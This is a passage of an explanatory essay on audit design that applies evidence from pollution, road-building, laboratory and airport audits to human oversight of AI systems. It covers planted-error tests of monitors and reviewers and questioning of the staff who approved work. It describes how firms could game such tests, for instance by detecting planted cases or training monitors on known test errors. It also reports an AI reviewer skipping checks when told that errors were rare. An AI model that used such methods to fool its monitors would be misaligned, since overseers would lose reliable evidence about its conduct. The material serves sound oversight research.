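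Late in the second year, the engineers also took readings at plants in the old system, without warning the auditors. The legal limit for particles in chimney gas was 150 milligrams per cubic meter. Auditors in the old system reported 73% of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, and only 7% above it. The engineers found 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit. They also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, which suggests that many auditors wrote down a safe number because it was cheaper than measuring, rather than adjusting a real measurement.

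Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant in the old system and about 5% in the new one. Some false reporting continued, since auditors in the new system placed 39% of particle readings just under the limit, while back-checks found 14% there.

### The same auditors under two systems

The new system's results cannot be explained by its attracting more honest auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems, the share of readings it reported as compliant was 18 percentage points lower at plants in the new system. Without that adjustment, the difference was 15 points. Better pay alone does not explain the result either, because a firm with more money could have afforded to measure properly at every plant. A stricter comparison, which also subtracts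 the back-check reading, gives a difference in the same direction but is too imprecise to rule out chance.

The trial's most useful finding for audit designers is that the same firms, with the same certificates and training, filed false reports for clients who had chosen them and mostly true ones for clients who hadn't. Regulators who respond to bad audits by requiring better-qualified auditors may therefore not be addressing the cause.

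The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the new system than in the old. Most of the improvement was in wastewater, and almost all of it came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This is probably because the board seldom threatened closure or cut off the power when its own inspectors found a plant slightly over a limit, but took one of these steps in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit. Capping a few extreme readings at plants in the old system lowers the estimated improvement to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think the readings were genuine.

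### Four reforms tested as one package

The sample was too small to test the four parts separately, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. Accuracy pay may have contributed, since reported pollution in the new system jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, when the bonus began, and did not jump in the old system. But the trial did not randomize when the bonus started, so something else may have changed at the same time.

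The parts also depend on one another. An auditor whom nobody checks can take a higher fee without doing better work. Back-checks help less if plants still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency still brings in business. Random assignment does not help much if the fee won't cover the cost of taking samples. The Gujarat result is therefore weak support for a regulator who wants to copy only the cheapest part.

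In a parallel trial, the researchers roughly doubled ordinary government inspections at randomly chosen plants, from two a year to four. The board cited more plants for violations, but pollution did not fall significantly, according to preliminary results that Duflo and colleagues gave in a 2013 report for the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which funds such trials. They suggest that the extra inspections did little to deter pollution because a citation was still several steps away from a punishment.

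The new audit system cost about $1,300 per plant, and Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the benefits of cleaner air and water at $7,300. They warn that the effect could fade over a longer period, for instance if the engineers doing the back-checks began to collude with the auditors.

### Certain audits of Indonesian roads

In Gujarat the auditors were private firms that had an incentive to please their clients. Olken (2007) studied government auditors, who had no such clients, in 608 villages on Java, Indonesia, in *Monitoring Corruption*. Each village was about to surface a dirt road with a public grant, typically of about $8,800, and normally had a 4% chance of an audit. Before the villages bought any materials, Olken told a random group of them that auditors would certainly come and would read out their findings at an open village meeting.

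To find out how much money disappeared, engineers dug samples from each finished road and estimated how much rock, sand and gravel it contained. They also asked local suppliers about prices and workers about wages, then compared the estimated cost with the village's accounts. Some sand blows away during construction even when nobody steals any, so Olken had four short test roads built to measure how much material is normally lost.

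In villages with the usual small chance of an audit, 27.7% of the spending was missing. With a certain audit, it was 19.2%. The exact size of the effect is uncertain, since Olken's estimates range from about 5 to 9 points depending on the method and on which parts of the project they include, and the smallest could be due to chance. The audits helped even though, according to J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, people often considered the audit agency itself corrupt. (J-PAL is a research network that runs randomized trials.)

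A fifth of the money still went missing in villages that knew an audit was certain. The auditors reported at least one problem in 90% of the villages they visited, but most of the problems were procedural. Half of the villages had not kept the daily ledger properly, and 38% had not followed the rules for choosing suppliers. A missing receipt does not prove theft, and prosecutions of village officials were rare. In inspection game terms, the chance that a certain audit would expose anything punishable was well below 100%.

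The paperwork was still somewhat informative. Where the auditors scored a village's administration one standard deviation better, the engineers found 5.5 percentage points less missing. If oversight logs are similar, an untidy log justifies a closer look at an office but is weak evidence of what happened there.

Village officials seem to have found another way to benefit, by getting their relatives jobs on the project. The auditors checked the accounts and the road but not who was hired. In audited villages, relatives of village officials became about 8 percentage points more likely to work on the road for pay, and relatives of the project's head 14 points more likely. Across all households, 30% had a member who did such work. Project heads worried about the audit might instead have hired relatives because they trusted them. Olken leans toward favoritism, partly because officials' relatives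 were more likely to get the better-paid skilled jobs, but calls the evidence suggestive.

### Villagers as auditors

In other villages, the same trial tested whether residents could do the auditors' job. Olken's team handed out 300 or 500 invitations to the meetings where officials had to account for the money. Normally the village head invited people and could fill the room with supporters. Some villages also got anonymous comment forms, which the team summarized aloud at the meetings. Attendance rose by about 40%, and residents returned roughly 140 completed forms per meeting. Yet total missing spending fell by only about 2 or 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

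The invitations reduced missing wages by between 14 and 22 percentage points but hardly changed missing materials. According to Olken, a laborer has a personal reason to check his own wages, while a thicker layer of rock benefits each person too little for anyone to complain. Comment forms also reduced missing spending in some cases, but only when schoolchildren took them home, which kept the village government from steering them to its friends.

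In *Monitoring Corruption*, which shares its main title with Olken's paper, Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) reanalyzed his experiment. They found that community monitoring had a large effect in villages that were not certain to be audited, but that the effect disappeared in villages that were. They argue that people leave the checking to auditors when they expect a credible audit. This finding comes from splitting an existing sample and needs a new trial to confirm it, but it suggests a risk for AI oversight. If claimants, caseworkers and advice services all hear that an official auditor will examine the benefit office, they may check less carefully themselves. Claimants do still have a personal stake, as the laborers in Olken's experiment did, and a woman refused benefits because of a misread payslip will check her own case more eagerly than any sample of cases.

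### Cameras for teachers and time stamps for nurses

Two attendance trials in the Indian district of Udaipur, which had very different results, are more relevant to oversight logs because both used records that were hard to falsify.

Seva Mandir, a charity, ran small village schools with one teacher each. Teachers were often absent, and the schools closed when they were. *Incentives Work* (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, 2012) describes a trial in which the charity gave teachers at 57 randomly chosen schools a camera with a tamper-proof clock. A pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day. A day counted only if the photos were at least five hours apart and showed at least eight children. Teachers normally earned 1,000 rupees a month. In camera schools, they earned 1,000 rupees for 20 days' work, gained 50 for each extra day and lost 50 for each day short of 20, but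 never received less than 500.

Independent observers made unannounced monthly visits to every school. Over 30 months they found 42% of teachers absent in the ordinary schools and 21% in the camera schools. To test the log itself, Duflo, Hanna and Ryan compared the photos with the visits on 1,337 occasions. The two matched 80% of the time. In another 13% of cases the school was open but the photos did not qualify, so the teacher lost money. Only 4% looked like gaming, where the teacher took photos at the start and end of the day but left in between.

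After a year, test scores were also 0.17 standard deviations higher in camera schools than in ordinary schools, and teachers who were present were as likely to be teaching. Attendance is an unusually good thing to reward here because a teacher who is already at school loses little by teaching. Opening an approval screen is a worse thing to reward because the caseworker still has almost all the work of the review to do.

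Nurses at government health posts in the same district had to use a time-stamping machine. In the trial's registry entry, Banerjee and colleagues describe the machine as locked and password-protected, with a register fixed to the wall for the stamps. The health administration agreed to punish the worst absentees. In *Putting a band-aid on a corpse* (2008), Banerjee, Glennerster and Duflo report that the system was extremely effective at first. After a few months, the local health administration began letting nurses claim more and more "exempt days", and after eighteen months the system had no effect.

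Suppose a nurse is supposed to work 20 days a month and comes in on 10, so her attendance is 50%. If her supervisor exempts 8 of the days she missed, her recorded attendance rises to 10 days out of 12, or 83%. The record now understates how many days she was supposed to work, even though every stamp in the register is genuine and nobody has tampered with the machine.

The camera scheme had exceptions too. Seva Mandir credited holidays and training days automatically, and a teacher with a broken camera got credit for the lost day by phoning within 48 hours. But Seva Mandir wanted its schools open, so it had no reason to be generous with exceptions. According to J-PAL's *Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India*, nurses' attendance, by contrast, was a low priority for the health administration, and supervisors quickly undermine such schemes if they have any discretion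 over them. An accurate log is therefore of little use when the people who grant exceptions don't want to enforce the rule.

The lottery did not determine who controlled the exceptions, though, so the two trials alone don't prove this. J-PAL points out that the charity had more freedom in its own schools than a government would have. The charity's teachers also had no permanent jobs. Still, in a later trial of better attendance records at Indian health centers, officials at every level were similarly reluctant to use the data against absent staff because they feared discord, even though the government had started the reform itself.

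A benefit office could create many equivalents of exempt days. Its manager might let claims labeled "urgent", "low-risk" or "bulk update" skip human review, each for a sensible reason. If those labels spread from 5% to 50% of claims, the office can still truthfully report that people reviewed every claim that required review. An auditor should therefore calculate the share of all claims that people reviewed, and somebody outside the office should approve the labels.

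### Trials of announced and unannounced visits

Restaurant records from Los Angeles and Las Vegas are good evidence for surprise inspections, but the randomized evidence is less clear. Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017), in *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys*, ran a trial in 23 of Denmark's 30 public hospitals. All 23 received a date for a meeting with the surveyors and assumed that the inspection would take place over the two days before it. It did at 11 hospitals, but the surveyors arrived about three months early at the other 12.

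Teams of one doctor and one nurse rated each department they visited on 113 indicators, such as whether staff identified patients correctly. Most indicators had a four-point scale, and Ehlers and colleagues counted only the top rating as compliance. Hospitals given warning complied in 96.5% of ratings, compared with 96.0% for hospitals given none. After adjustment, the difference was 0.6 percentage points, which chance could easily explain.

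This rules out the five-point gap that the researchers had expected, but not a smaller one that would still matter. The margin of error allows for up to 2.5 points more failures in the surprise visits, on top of a failure rate of only 3.5%. A 31% increase, like the one in critical violations in Las Vegas, would be about 1.1 points, which this trial could not have detected. Ratings from the same hospital also resembled one another much more than the researchers had assumed when planning the trial, so the 16,202 ratings carried far less information than the same number of independent ratings would have.

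The hospitals with warning may not have prepared either. The researchers had agreed to keep the results from the public and out of accreditation decisions, so managers had no formal reason to prepare. Ehlers and colleagues mention rumors, which they could not confirm, that some managers had decided to do nothing. Surveyors may therefore have seen ordinary practice in both groups. If so, the trial provides little evidence about audits in which a firm's license or reputation is at stake.

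In 2010, the Salt Lake Valley Health Department in Utah ran a pilot whose results seem to support announcing inspections in advance. It randomly assigned some restaurants to announced inspections and left others on the usual unannounced schedule. In the announced group, the odds of a personal hygiene violation were 89% lower afterward than before, and the odds of a violation for dirty equipment were 81% lower. An 89% drop in odds would take a restaurant from an even chance of a hygiene violation to a chance of about 10%. The restaurants on the usual schedule showed no significant change.

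These improvements are large, but as in Las Vegas, they are in faults that a kitchen can fix at short notice. Staff may have cleaned up for the inspector and then gone back to their old habits, or they may have learned the rules while preparing and kept following them. To find out which, inspectors would have to return without warning a few months after an announced visit. Even temporary preparation might be worth having where enforcement is weak, as Lazear's model suggests, but a regulator shouldn't treat a score from an announced visit as a measure of everyday hygiene.

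In the more successful trials, the people being audited knew an audit was coming. Plants in Gujarat knew when their auditor would come, under both systems, and villages in Java knew from the start that they would be audited. In Gujarat, the auditors could not predict which of their own readings someone would repeat. Warning also does less harm when the evidence already exists, since a village could not easily add rock to a finished road on the morning of the audit. For oversight logs, keeping the audit date secret therefore matters less than keeping secret which past cases will be checked, except where the auditor wants to watch people work.

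### AI firms that choose and pay their auditors

An AI firm that hires someone to check its human oversight is in the same position as a plant under Gujarat's old system. An auditor who reports that half the reviews are empty may lose that client, and other firms will hear about it. Duflo and colleagues believe this conflict of interest exists in every market for outside audits, and in every such market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor. They caution that their results come from one reform in one setting, but the conflict should arise in AI audits too, because it depends on who pays the auditor and not on what the auditor measures. Certification, rotation and the threat of decertification did not overcome it in Gujarat.

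A low price is an easy warning sign to apply to audits of AI oversight logs. Suppose an auditor should read 228 log entries, the earlier figure for an auditor who recognizes only one in five empty reviews, and takes 20 minutes to compare each with its documents. That is 76 hours of work, or $7,600 at $100 an hour. A firm that pays $3,000 for its audit probably hasn't paid for that work.

Back-checks should transfer too, and would be easier in one respect because a decided claim doesn't change. In Gujarat, the engineers usually came more than a week after the auditor, when the plant might have been running differently. For example, an auditor might examine 200 claims and report that the system made 10 errors, of which caseworkers caught 9. If a second team then decides the same claims again and finds 30 errors, including those 9, the caseworkers' catch rate falls from 90% to 30%, and the regulator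 also learns that the auditor missed at least 20 errors. As in Gujarat, the second team should never be able to compete for the firm's business.

Two experienced caseworkers may disagree about a claim, whereas two honest engineers should roughly agree on a chimney reading. Paying auditors of claims for accuracy would therefore partly reward them for guessing the second team's opinions. A regulator could limit the bonus to cases with a clear right answer, such as a misread payslip, but auditors will then take most care over those cases.

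Random assignment is harder to copy for the largest AI developers. Gujarat had several dozen certified audit firms, and a factory visit took about a day. An auditor of an advanced AI system may need weeks to learn how it works, as well as access to information the developer wants to protect. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than one year where a client's business is hard to learn. Even with only a handful of qualified auditors, a lottery would stop the developer from picking the most lenient one. But it would help little if the auditor hoped to sell the developer consulting work the following year, so the rules would also have to address that.

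Firms that only use AI, for instance to screen job applicants or decide claims, are numerous enough for a proper trial. A regulator could assign auditors by lottery to half of them, pay those auditors from a levy on all the firms, and have a second team recheck a sample from both halves. It would also need to decide in advance what happens to a firm whose reviews are found to be empty. Gujarat's worst polluters reduced their pollution when the audit reports became accurate, but they already knew that the board was willing to cut off their electricity.

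## Tests that plant known errors or question the reviewer

Even an honest auditor cannot tell from a log whether a caseworker read the payslip attached to a claim. The auditor can test this by planting errors and counting how many the caseworkers correct. For example, the auditor could add 50 invented housing-benefit claims to the ordinary queue over several months, in which the AI system appears to have counted a redundancy payment as monthly salary. If caseworkers correct 20 of them, their catch rate for that kind of error is 40%. An office could lengthen its logged review times by disabling the "approve" button for four minutes, but that would raise the catch rate only if caseworkers used the time to check the payslip.

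Caseworkers who overturned every refusal would catch all 50 errors, so the auditor also has to count how often they overrule correct recommendations. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a conceptual paper on AI-written software, therefore mixes the flawed test cases with matched cases that have no flaw.

The auditor must also define what counts as a catch, since a caseworker may overrule a planted refusal because it looks harsh, without noticing the redundancy payment. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 people reviewed an AI system's data analysis that contained eight planted defects. One defect was that the analysis left out everyone who had never used a software tool, although it was supposed to show how many people had adopted it. The researchers tied each catch to words the participant had written.

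### Known test samples and disguised ones

Medical laboratories have decades of experience with test samples of known content. In an open test, an outside body mails the laboratory a sample that staff can tell is a test. In a blind test, the sample arrives with the ordinary work under an invented patient's name.

In the 1970s, the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC) sent laboratories identical samples, both openly as mailed tests and disguised as patients' samples. Most laboratories did acceptably on the mailed tests, but many did poorly on the disguised samples. Because the samples were identical, a difference in difficulty cannot explain the gap.

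Hansen and colleagues (1985) ran a blind test of 13 laboratories that screened urine for 262 drug treatment sites. The laboratories missed between 11% and 94% of the samples that contained barbiturates, and the researchers concluded that the laboratories took more care with samples they knew were tests. In *Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing*, Davis, Hawks and Blanke (1988) studied 50 commercial laboratories that had volunteered, and found more apparent misses in blind tests than in open ones. The researchers had serious trouble running the blind tests and comparing the two sets of results, so their study is better evidence that a gap existed than of its size.

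Laboratories have good reason to take this extra care. *Evaluation of mycology laboratory proficiency testing* points out that regulators penalize wrong answers on open tests, so those tests may measure a laboratory's best work instead of its typical work. According to MediaLab, a training provider, US rules try to prevent special treatment by requiring laboratories to test these samples alongside their regular patient samples and the same number of times. Laboratories also must not compare results with other laboratories or send them the samples. But technicians who follow these rules still know which samples are tests.

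Open tests are useful alongside blind ones. If caseworkers catch 90% of errors in an open test and 40% in a blind one, they know how to review a claim but don't usually do it, perhaps because the queue is too long. If they catch 45% and 40%, more time alone probably won't help, and the office should look at training and at what the screen shows them. In a similar effort by the CDC, trained staff visited laboratories that had performed badly in its mailed tests and used reference samples to trace the source of the errors (Boone, Hansen and colleagues, 1982, *Laboratory evaluation and assistance efforts*).

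### The cost of a convincing fake case

Blind tests are much harder to run than open ones. Peterson and Gaensslen (2001), in *Developing Criteria for Model External DNA Proficiency Testing*, tried them on American crime laboratories for the Department of Justice. They had to manufacture biological evidence for invented crimes and persuade police agencies to submit it as real.

In one of the first ten tests, the laboratory recognized the case as a test. Two more tests were never completed, one because of a backlog and the other because of a communications problem between researchers and police. Ten tests are too few to show how often laboratories would recognize tests in a larger program. Peterson and Gaensslen estimated that a blind test would cost between 7 and 50 times as much as an open one, depending on its complexity and on their assumptions. They also needed a procedure for removing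 the invented DNA profiles from databases afterward.

The Houston Forensic Science Center, a large crime laboratory, has since made blind testing routine. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes the program, which covers six sections, including toxicology, firearms and fingerprints. Before it began, staff studied how evidence normally reaches each section so that the fake cases would look real. Ordinary proficiency tests differ from casework in their packaging and paperwork, according to *Blind testing in firearms*. Houston's program shows that a laboratory can sustain blind testing, but the laboratory's own staff make and submit the samples, so outsiders who rely on the scores have to trust the staff.

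A fake benefit claim should be easier to create than a fake crime, since it consists mostly of documents and database entries. Planting the error is harder. The auditor has to find a claim that the AI system gets wrong, or else change the system's recommendation before the caseworker sees it, which probably requires help from the firm's engineers. The auditor also has to make sure that a missed error does no harm. Someone must cancel any payment to an invented claimant or, if the auditor altered a real claim, stop the refusal letter before it reaches the claimant.

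### Fictitious weapons and covert tests at airports

Airports plant test cases every day. Many use threat image projection, software that adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener spots it. Under EU rules, many airports retrain screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate and don't let them return to screening until they pass a test.

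*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the projected threats. Earlier studies found hit rates of about 80% to 90%. But some projected threats look fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of the images, and the ratings imply that about 34% of projected images look unrealistic. Some showed a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. Others showed a gun on top of a small purse, where no attacker would put it. The problem affected 65% of images when the software had placed the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it had placed the threat in a bag.

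A simple calculation shows how much recognizable plants can inflate a score. If reviewers recognize a share r of the plants and catch all of those, and they catch a share c of the rest, the measured catch rate is

> r + (1 − r)c

With a measured rate of 88% and r at 34%, c is about 82%. So even if screeners caught every unrealistic image, they would still have caught most of the realistic ones. Recognizing plants would raise a weak office's score more. An office with a true catch rate of 40% would score 60% if its caseworkers recognized a third of the plants.

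Results are much worse in covert tests, in which an inspector tries to carry a mock weapon or bomb through the checkpoint. The US government usually keeps these results secret, but ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover teams from the Department of Homeland Security's Inspector General had succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts, a 96% failure rate for the screeners. It reported a failure rate of around 80% for another round in 2017.

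The figures come from different countries, but the two methods would probably give different results even at the same checkpoint. Image projection tests how well one person reads an image. A covert tester picks a hiding place that might work and has to get past the whole checkpoint, including the body search. In one of the 2015 attempts, according to ABC News, screeners searched a tester who had set off an alarm and still missed the fake bomb taped to the tester's back. Image projection could not have exposed that failure. It is still useful for comparing screeners, since those with higher hit rates also do better on a separate certification test, but the hit rate is a poor guide to how many real weapons get through.

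An AI auditor can choose between the same two methods. The auditor can test a caseworker by placing a wrong recommendation in their queue, or test the whole office by submitting a false claim from outside, as a member of the public would. The second method also tests any rule that lets "low-risk" claims skip human review. An office that exempted half its claims from review could do well on the first test and badly on the second.

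### Missing what rarely appears

People searching for something miss it more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Wolfe and others later found the effect in newly trained airport screeners too.

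Riz à Porta and colleagues attribute the lower catch rate when errors are rare to a shift in how readily people respond. Suppose a caseworker feels some level of doubt about the recommendation on each claim. This doubt averages 0 for correct recommendations and 2 for wrong ones, and is normally distributed around each average with a standard deviation of 1. A caseworker who investigates any doubt above 1 catches 84% of the errors and needlessly investigates 16% of the correct recommendations. When errors are rare, nearly every investigation finds no error, so the caseworker may come to investigate only doubts above 2. That cuts the needless investigations to 2% of correct recommendations but lowers the catch rate to 50%, even though the caseworker can distinguish correct recommendations from wrong ones as well as before.

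A more accurate AI system can therefore lower its reviewers' catch rate, though the public may still be better off. If the system makes 10 errors in 100 claims and reviewers catch 84% of them, 1.6 errors get through. If it makes only 2 errors and reviewers catch 50%, 1 gets through. But a firm that assumed its reviewers still caught 84% would expect about 0.3 errors to get through rather than the 1 that does.

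The effect also complicates the audit, because planting errors makes them more common. Suppose an office decides 1,000 claims a week and the system gets 20 of them wrong. If the auditor adds 50 wrong recommendations in one week, the error rate rises from 2% to 6.7%, and caseworkers may be more alert until the audit ends. Adding one a week for 50 weeks raises the rate only to 2.1%. Either way, 50 planted errors give only a rough estimate of the catch rate. If caseworkers catch 40, the usual margin of error puts the true rate between about 69% and 91%, which is enough to tell a good office from a bad one but not to rank similar offices.

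Airports exploit the effect by constantly adding fake threat images to X-ray scans, partly to keep screeners used to finding threats. A firm could similarly plant errors in its reviewers' queue. If caseworkers know the errors are there but can't tell which cases contain them, the easiest way to score well is to check every claim properly, which is not true of most audit measures.

### Planted errors in tests of AI reviewers

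Most of the 2026 studies that planted errors tested AI models as reviewers, so they provide little evidence about how many errors people would catch. They do show how strongly the choice of errors affects the score.

In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), AI models reviewed short pieces of code with one planted bug each. Claude found all five textbook bugs, such as a mistake in the leap-year rule, in every run. Other bugs counted as errors only by the standards of a particular trade. For example, aircraft maintenance should be due after a set number of flying hours or flights, but the code waited for both. When several models reviewed code without being told the intended rule, detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the bug and the model. A firm that could choose its own test bugs could therefore get almost any score it wanted.

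In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Reviewers of benefit claims may have the same weakness, since a missing document is probably harder to notice than a wrong number. The severity of an error also matters. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in astrophysics and machine-learning papers. Three of the stronger AI systems caught 57–73% of the subtle errors, while the weakest missed nearly all of the blatant ones.

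*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) tested what happens when a reviewer trusts the system too much. An AI model checked short financial briefs, 30% of which contained a planted error, by looking up figures in company filings. When the model was given the true error rate, no errors got through. When Lijo told it that the rate was 3%, it made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. The model's instructions assigned a penalty to each lookup and each missed error, so its behavior largely followed from the numbers Lijo gave it. People may react differently, but an auditor should still record what reviewers have heard about the system's accuracy.

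Lijo also warns that planted defects can overstate detection. Some of the wrong figures in the briefs belonged to another company, so the same number appeared twice in the draft. The reviewer caught 89% of these errors but only 44–67% of the other kinds. Lijo planned to compare the planted errors with the drafting model's own, but the model made none in 140 briefs. Litvak likewise does not know how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers.

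Ghanem proposes measuring the problem by dividing reviewers' miss rate on the system's own errors by their miss rate on independently planted errors. If caseworkers miss 30% of the system's errors and 10% of the planted ones, the ratio is 3, and the planted test makes the office look much better than it is. But an auditor must back-check a sample of ordinary claims to find the 30%. The planted test can then run all year, with an occasional back-check to show how far to trust it.

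Studies of this kind also need enough separate cases. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) compared AI code review methods on planted defects, but the difference between two of the methods was too small for the experiment to detect. Planting more defects in the same few cases adds less information than it seems to, because a reviewer who reads one case carelessly is likely to miss several at once.

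### Apollo Research's proposal to test human reviewers

At the largest AI developers, automated monitors check what AI agents do and pass a tiny fraction of it to people. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., November 2026) proposes that companies test both the monitors and the people by planting flaws throughout their agents' work, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and reporting the share that neither identifies. The paper comes from Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous behavior.

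A combined detection rate for monitors and reviewers is harder to present misleadingly than separate rates. Suppose a company plants 100 flaws. Its monitors flag 80, and its reviewers, who see only those 80, recognize 60. The company could truthfully say that its monitors catch 80% of flaws and its reviewers catch 75% of those they see, even though 40 of the 100 got through.

Apollo, an outside organization, planted failures in records of real agent work to see what Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated reviewers would miss. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the human reviewers who follow these monitors. Anthropic said it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its human review step, and OpenAI listed reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

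A planted flaw can also show how quickly a company acts. In a real incident that OpenAI disclosed, its monitoring system flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A test that measured only the time to the flag would have missed most of the delay.

Pistillo and colleagues would use the same method for major decisions, such as whether to deploy a new model. The company would plant flawed proposals from AI agents and report what percentage people overrode. This would be harder to do well, because a company makes few decisions of that size and senior staff discuss them with one another. A fake proposal would be hard to disguise, and a handful would not give a reliable percentage. Pistillo and colleagues also caution that people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a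 test, so even a careful test will probably overstate how much they catch in ordinary work.

### How a firm could game planted cases

The most obvious way to game such a test is to recognize the plants. In the benefit office, a plant might be recognizable because the claimant has no earlier letters on file or the account was created the previous week. Engineers could write software to look for these signs and send suspected plants to the most careful caseworker. To prevent this, an auditor can build the plants from old claims and copy mistakes the system has made. Afterward, the auditor can show caseworkers both planted and ordinary claims and ask which are planted. If they do no better than guessing, the disguise probably worked, although software might still find traces that people overlook.

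Leaks are harder to stop because someone inside the organization usually has to help plant the errors. The auditor can use few helpers and tell each one about different plants. If caseworkers catch 90% of the plants one manager knew about and 40% of the others, that manager may well be the source of the leak.

Caseworkers can also warn one another about test cases. A message asking whether anyone else has had a claimant with a redundancy payment from the same closed factory could spoil a whole batch. For the same reason, laboratories are forbidden to compare results on test samples. The auditor should use each invented claimant once and vary the details.

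Coaching is more ambiguous. If every planted error is a misread payslip, managers will train caseworkers to read payslips, and claimants with redundancy payments will benefit. But the score will rise faster than the office's overall catch rate, because nobody has practiced spotting a missing tenancy agreement. Ghanem recommends treating the test set as sensitive and rotating it, and this applies to the kinds of error as well as the individual cases. Appeals that claimants have won are a good source of new errors. The firm should not choose which errors to plant, since it would have a strong incentive to pick ones like the leap-year bug.

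Keeping planted errors secret matters even more when the reviewer is an automated monitor. A caseworker may half remember last year's planted errors, but a firm can train a monitor on all of them and then report an excellent catch rate on the same set. An auditor who has to reuse old errors should report the results on new ones separately.

### Questioning the people who approved the work

Planted cases need a right answer, and much of the work at an AI developer has none. Comprehension audits, which Bodkin and colleagues proposed in October 2026, instead test whether the responsible staff understand what they approved. Auditors work inside the company for months. They choose a piece of work, such as a finished experiment or a change to how the company trains a model, and study it without telling the team. Then they call the team to a meeting at short notice.

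The meeting lasts perhaps ninety minutes and resembles the oral defense of a thesis. The staff explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it fails. They may use software to find and display the work but not to analyze it or produce answers. No one person has to know everything, as long as someone on the team can answer each important question. The staff do not have to explain the AI model's behavior beyond what the industry generally understands.

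If the team fails, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the team fixes the problem. After repeated failures, the whole unit can lose its authority to release. Bodkin and colleagues don't want individuals disciplined, partly so that staff have less reason to cheat. Managers would still have plenty of reason to coach their staff, because a paused release could be very expensive.

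The design limits coaching in several ways. The notice is too short for the team to learn a large piece of work from scratch, and auditors can depart from their list of questions when an answer sounds rehearsed. Staff must say if they learned something only after they approved the work, and auditors look for supporting documents from that time. If the team delays the meeting past the deadline, the work goes on hold as if it had failed. The company proposes who attends, but the auditors compare the names with the project's history and can ask for others. An appeal should rely mainly on the original meeting, so that the team doesn't get extra time to study.

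The auditors' own position creates some weaknesses. They may depend on the company for income or access, as auditors in Gujarat's old system did. They can also decide, after preparing, that a piece of work doesn't need a meeting, so a friendly auditor could spare a team that was likely to fail. Bodkin and colleagues would not let auditors skip the meeting for work chosen at random, and they want a review board to watch how often auditors skip it for other work. Nobody has yet tried the audits at an AI company, and Bodkin and colleagues say the grading rules still need practical experience.

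A good explanation also doesn't guarantee a careful review. An engineer may understand a design thoroughly and still miss a backdoor in the code, so a company would need to plant flaws as well as question reviewers.

A caseworker in the benefit office who decides sixty claims in a shift also can't be expected to remember one from last month. An auditor could instead visit during the shift, pick a claim decided in the past hour and ask how the caseworker reached the decision. A caseworker who had skipped the payslip could still open it during the conversation and give a sensible answer, so the auditor should copy the document server's access records before asking.

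## Paying and penalizing for outcomes

A regulator could measure outcomes instead of testing the review process with planted errors and interviews. It might, for example, penalize a benefit office for each wrong refusal it sends out. This should be harder to fake than a form, because a caseworker can click "approve" without reading the payslip, but the office would still be penalized if the refusal was wrong. It also lets the office choose how to reduce wrong refusals. If most of them involve redundancy payments, correcting the software that adds up income may prevent more errors than having a person spend four minutes on each claim, but the office would get no credit for that correction in an audit of review times.

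Governments and aid donors have rewarded outcomes in medicine, job training and vaccination for decades, and some of their schemes produced data good enough to see what happened.

### Published death rates for heart surgery

In December 1990, New York State began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery, an operation that routes blood around blocked heart arteries. It added rates for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania began publishing both that year. State agencies calculated the rates from clinical data that hospitals supplied and adjusted them for how ill the patients were. Deaths among bypass patients fell, and early studies credited publication of the rates.

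A surgeon can lower their death rate by operating better or by turning away patients who are likely to die. Report cards adjust for how ill patients are, which is supposed to make the second tactic pointless. But a surgeon who examines a patient can notice risks that aren't in the data. Even if the adjustment is right on average, a few unlucky deaths can damage a surgeon's reputation far more than a few lucky survivals can improve it. In one survey, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

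*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) tested this by comparing elderly bypass patients with elderly heart attack patients. Surgeons usually plan a bypass and can decline to do it, whereas hospitals have to take the heart attack patients who arrive. The study roughly measured how ill patients were by their hospital spending and days in hospital during the previous year. After the report cards, bypass patients in the two states were between 3.7% and 5.3% less ill relative to the trend elsewhere, while heart attack patients were no less ill.

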